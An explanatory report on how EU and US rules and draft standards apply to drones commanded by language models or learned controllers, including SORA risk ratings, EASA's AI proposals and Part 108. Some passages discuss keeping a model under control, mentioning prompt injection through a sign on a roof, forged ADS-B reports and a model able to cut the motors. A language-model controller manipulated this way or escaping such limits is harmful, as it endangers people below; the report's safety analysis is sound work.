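The study shows the danger of putting every safeguard on one processor. The autopilot's geofence and failsafes usually run on the same flight controller, and DroneServer's kill switch also works through it, so a single hardware fault could disable all of them. A separate circuit that cuts power to the motors would avoid that weakness, but a fault in that circuit could bring down a healthy aircraft.

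## What do regulators and standards require?

As of early December 2026, the binding rules for civil drone operators cover the flight, the pilot and the aircraft, and mostly apply the same way whether a script or a language model gives the commands. The documents that specifically address learned controllers are drafts or guidance.

| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2019/947 | Civil drone flights | In force |
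| SORA 2.5 | A method for assessing a flight's risk | Accepted way of complying with Regulation 2019/947 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Security of digital products | In force, but most duties start in December 2027 |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Trustworthy AI in aviation | Proposal |
| EASA's Concept Paper, Issue 03 | Technical guidance on aviation AI | Proposed guidance |
| US Part 107 | Small drones, normally within the pilot's sight | In force |
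| US Part 108 | Routine flights beyond the pilot's sight | Proposal, with the final rule under review |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Machine learning in aircraft | Draft industry standard |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Autonomy in weapons | Binds the US military, with an update ordered |

### Risk assessment in Europe

Under EU law, low-risk drone flights fall into the "open" category and need no advance approval. In this category, the drone must weigh less than 25 kilograms, stay within 120 metres of the ground and normally remain in the pilot's sight. Most flights beyond the pilot's sight fall into the "specific" category, for which the operator usually needs an authorisation from the national aviation authority.

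To get one, operators commonly use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, adopted version 2.5 in 2025. The main steps are:

1. **Ground risk.** The operator looks up a score based on the drone's size, its top speed and how many people live below.
2. **Air risk.** The operator assigns a class from a to d, according to the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft.
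3. **Assurance level.** A table combines the two into a level from I to VI, called the SAIL.
4. **Evidence.** The SAIL determines which safety objectives the operator must meet and how strong the proof must be.

A drone 0.9 metres across with a top speed of 20 metres per second has a ground risk score of 3 over farmland with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre. With air risk class b, which is typical of low flight over open country, the operation is rated SAIL II. Over a suburb with 4,000 people per square kilometre, the score rises to 5 and the rating to SAIL IV, unless the operator can show that a mitigation reduces the risk. At SAIL IV, EASA has to verify the drone's design.

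This calculation doesn't depend on the type of controller, so replacing a script with a language model leaves the SAIL unchanged. It does affect the evidence an operator can use for containment, SORA's requirement to show that a likely failure won't carry the drone out of its planned area. A language model's pass rate isn't enough to show this, but a geofence in the autopilot could be, provided the model can't change it.

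The regulation requires operators in the specific category to protect the drone against unlawful interference and unauthorised access, but does not specify how. JARUS's cybersecurity extension to SORA gives more detailed criteria, which set the strength of protection according to the risk of the flight. An open MAVLink connection on a drone flying beyond visual line of sight would be hard to justify under the regulation, even though no article mentions message signing.

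### EASA's proposals for AI

Article 108 of the EU's AI Act requires the EU to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules, but those requirements don't apply directly to drones. EASA's Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 is the first step. According to EASA, it proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in the areas of aviation that Article 108 covers, and a framework that could later extend to other areas. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026.

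In a paper for a September 2026 meeting of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) still described both NPA 2025-07 and Issue 03 of its Concept Paper as proposals. The paper sorts AI systems by the role they leave to people:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyses information, with no link to decisions |
| 1 | Helps a person analyse information or decide |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically while a person oversees it |
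| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

A language-model agent that flies a drone while a pilot watches would probably be at Level 2. If nobody could realistically intervene, it would be at Level 3. EASA warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, because they also need training, alerts and a workable way to take over. A setup in which the pilot's stick override is off in Offboard mode would not meet those conditions.

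EASA's earlier guidance, Issue 02, covered only Levels 1 and 2. The proposed Issue 03 adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning (EASA, 2026), so policies such as RAPTOR would have European guidance for the first time. A ten-week consultation on the draft ended on 12 August. The draft limits general-purpose language models to low-criticality functions, whose failure would do little harm.

That limit fits the test results well. A model that picks which pylon to photograph next might qualify if the autopilot and a fixed fence control where the drone can go, but a model whose mistake could put the drone into a crowd would not. It is hard to show that the surrounding software keeps every mistake harmless, and that argument would fail if the model could call a function that cuts the motors.

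EASA proposes to match the checks on AI tools used by approved aviation organisations to how far people rely on the tools' output. A tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. By that reasoning, a company could more easily let a model draft an inspection route than command the flight, because a person can check the whole route before take-off.

### Does the Cyber Resilience Act reach drones?

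The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products with digital elements sold in the EU. It exempts products certified under EU aviation law and those made exclusively for defence. Most small civil drones have no aviation certificate, so the Act appears to apply to them.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act places duties mainly on manufacturers. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in one of their products. From 11 December 2027, new products must also have a secure default configuration and protection against unauthorised access. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree on a different default configuration only if the product is tailor-made.

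The Act will make it harder to sell drones with the open MAVLink default behind CVE-2026-1579. PX4's developers leave security to the integrator, and the Act will require a company that sells finished drones under its own name to take on that job. Open-source projects that don't sell their software have lighter duties or none. The Act doesn't require a company that only flies drones to secure them, although the drones it buys may be safer because of the Act.

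### Flights beyond sight in the United States

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates small commercial drones under Part 107. The drone must weigh less than 55 pounds (25 kilograms), and a certificated remote pilot must be able to direct it and normally keep it in sight. The pilot must also ensure that the drone poses no undue hazard if control is lost for any reason. Part 107 does not require approval of the autopilot or the software commanding it, and has no specific cybersecurity requirement. A company can therefore connect a language model to a drone without telling the FAA, but the pilot remains responsible for what the drone does.

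In 2024, the FAA published a roadmap for assuring the safety of AI in aviation. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. It favours starting with low-risk uses. The roadmap is a plan for the agency's work and places no duties on operators.

Today a company needs a Part 107 waiver to fly an unmanned aircraft beyond the pilot's sight, and the FAA decides each request separately. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* describes the proposed Part 108 as a separate route for more complex missions, including infrastructure inspection, that would let qualified operators fly without these waivers.

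The FAA has been slow to issue the final rule. DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) calculated that an executive order required it by 2 April 2026. Congress set a separate deadline of 7 December 2026, 16 months after the rule was proposed on 7 August 2025. On 3 December, Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) reported that the final rule had been under White House review since 10 July. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) includes the rule in its timeline, but operators still need waivers until it takes effect.

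According to DLA Piper's summary, the proposal would require operators to adopt cybersecurity policies and procedures, and certain staff would need security threat assessments by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). These assessments could make it harder for an insider to misuse a signing key, but they would not prevent prompt injection through a stranger's sign on a roof. A company using a language model would have to cover that risk in its own procedures.

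The proposal would also create a security problem by requiring crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones under certain conditions. Ryan notes that the FAA reopened public comments on this in January, and that a later Government Accountability Office report found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance. Messages in ADS-B, the main broadcast system, have no signature to show who sent them, so a learned controller that steers away from every reported aircraft could react to a forged report. Operators would need to consider that before relying on broadcasts alone.

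In 2024, CISA and the FBI published voluntary guidance on Chinese-made drones for organisations that run critical infrastructure. Their recommendations include keeping drones on a separate network, encrypting their connections, updating firmware and deleting data after use. These precautions make sense for drones from any country, but they concern networks and data, so an operator could follow all of them and still allow a language model to cut the motors.

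### A standard that leaves out most policies

Regulators often accept an industry standard as a way of proving compliance. For machine learning in aircraft, the main candidate is ED-324/ARP6983, a joint draft by the standards bodies EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States. It covers only models that learn from labelled examples (supervised learning) and don't change in service.

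A landing-pad classifier could fit this description, because its developer can collect and label images, show that they represent the places where the drone will fly, and test the finished network on images it has never seen. A policy trained by reinforcement learning has no labeled correct answers. Its data comes from its own attempts in a simulator, so its developer would also have to justify the simulator and the reward.

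The draft therefore leaves out PX4's experimental network, the racing policies, and any model that keeps learning in flight. RAPTOR is harder to classify because it was trained to copy its teachers, which is a supervised method, but the teachers were trained by reinforcement learning. A regulator could reasonably ask how anyone knows that the teachers' outputs were correct. Language models also fit the draft poorly, since developers commonly refine them with reinforcement learning and train them on far more text than anyone could check.

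The exclusion leaves developers without an agreed method of proving these controllers safe, though it doesn't make the controllers illegal. The lack of a method makes a simple safeguard around the controller more attractive. An engineer can develop that safeguard with established software standards or follow the run-time assurance pattern in ASTM F3269.

### Military drones

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers armed drones but not unarmed ones that only take photographs. It requires rigorous testing of hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. If machine learning later changes how the system operates, the military has to test it again. A drone that improves its recognition of tanks during a mission would have difficulty meeting that requirement.

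The directive also requires cybersecurity, protection against tampering, and controls that let trained operators switch functions on and off. An autonomous weapon must stop or request further human input if it can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. These requirements cover many of the failures seen in civil tests, but the directive doesn't set a pass rate or a maximum reaction time.

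In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the text to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, still described the update as pending on 24 July. The deadline fell by the end of September, so a supplier should check which version is current before relying on the 2023 wording.

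The memorandum also requires that no company be able to disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. For a drone that depends on a remote model, this would guard against a provider replacing the tested version with a new one. But it also removes a way for the provider to stop a model that turns out to be dangerous, which makes the operator's override more important.

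Congress may write more detailed requirements into law. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would require human supervision, a way to intervene or end an operation, and a fail-safe that allows manual control. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would also codify the directive's review process and create a record of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational test office would have to check the systems, although that year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

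### Approvals for a language model on an inspection drone

Suppose a company wants a language model on the ground to command a small multicopter that inspects power lines. The model chooses the next pylon and calls functions that fly the aircraft there, while a qualified pilot supervises and can take over.

| Flight | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Within the pilot's sight | Remote pilot certificate, registration and Remote ID (a broadcast of the drone's identity), with permission for controlled airspace | Operator registration and pilot training, if the flight meets the open category's conditions |
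| Beyond sight, today | The same, plus a Part 107 waiver | Usually an operational authorisation, commonly based on SORA |
| Beyond sight, under Part 108 as proposed | A permit or certificate, approval of the area, a compliant aircraft, cybersecurity procedures and some staff checks | No change |

None of these is an approval of the language model itself. For flights within the pilot's sight, the company may never have to show a regulator how the model works. This is a gap, because a model can cut the motors over a footpath beside the pilot as easily as it can ten kilometres away.

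For flights beyond visual line of sight, the model becomes part of a wider safety case. In the US, the company must convince the FAA that it can fly safely under the terms of a waiver. Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight* (2025) explains that under the proposed Part 108, the drone would normally stay below 400 feet and the company would need approval for the area before flying. A certificate would allow larger aircraft and fleets than a permit but require more safety procedures and a training programme, so a small inspection business might prefer a permit.

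The European application would start with SORA. A rural line could be rated SAIL II, while the same line through a suburb could be rated SAIL IV. If the pilot could no longer intervene, the flight would also count as autonomous under EU law, and the company could not fly in the open category and would lose much of its argument for human oversight.

In both places, the easiest application to defend would give the model very little control over the drone. The model could request positions along the line, but could not change parameters, turn off a failsafe or cut the motors. The autopilot would enforce the geofence, the pilot's radio would bypass the model, and the drone would hover if the model took too long to respond. The company could then test each of these safeguards without predicting everything the model might do.

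The company should also record the exact model version it tested. A provider can update a remote model without touching the drone, and EASA lists model updates among the factors that can alter an AI system's behaviour. The company would need a contract that fixes the version, or a plan to repeat its tests whenever the version changes.
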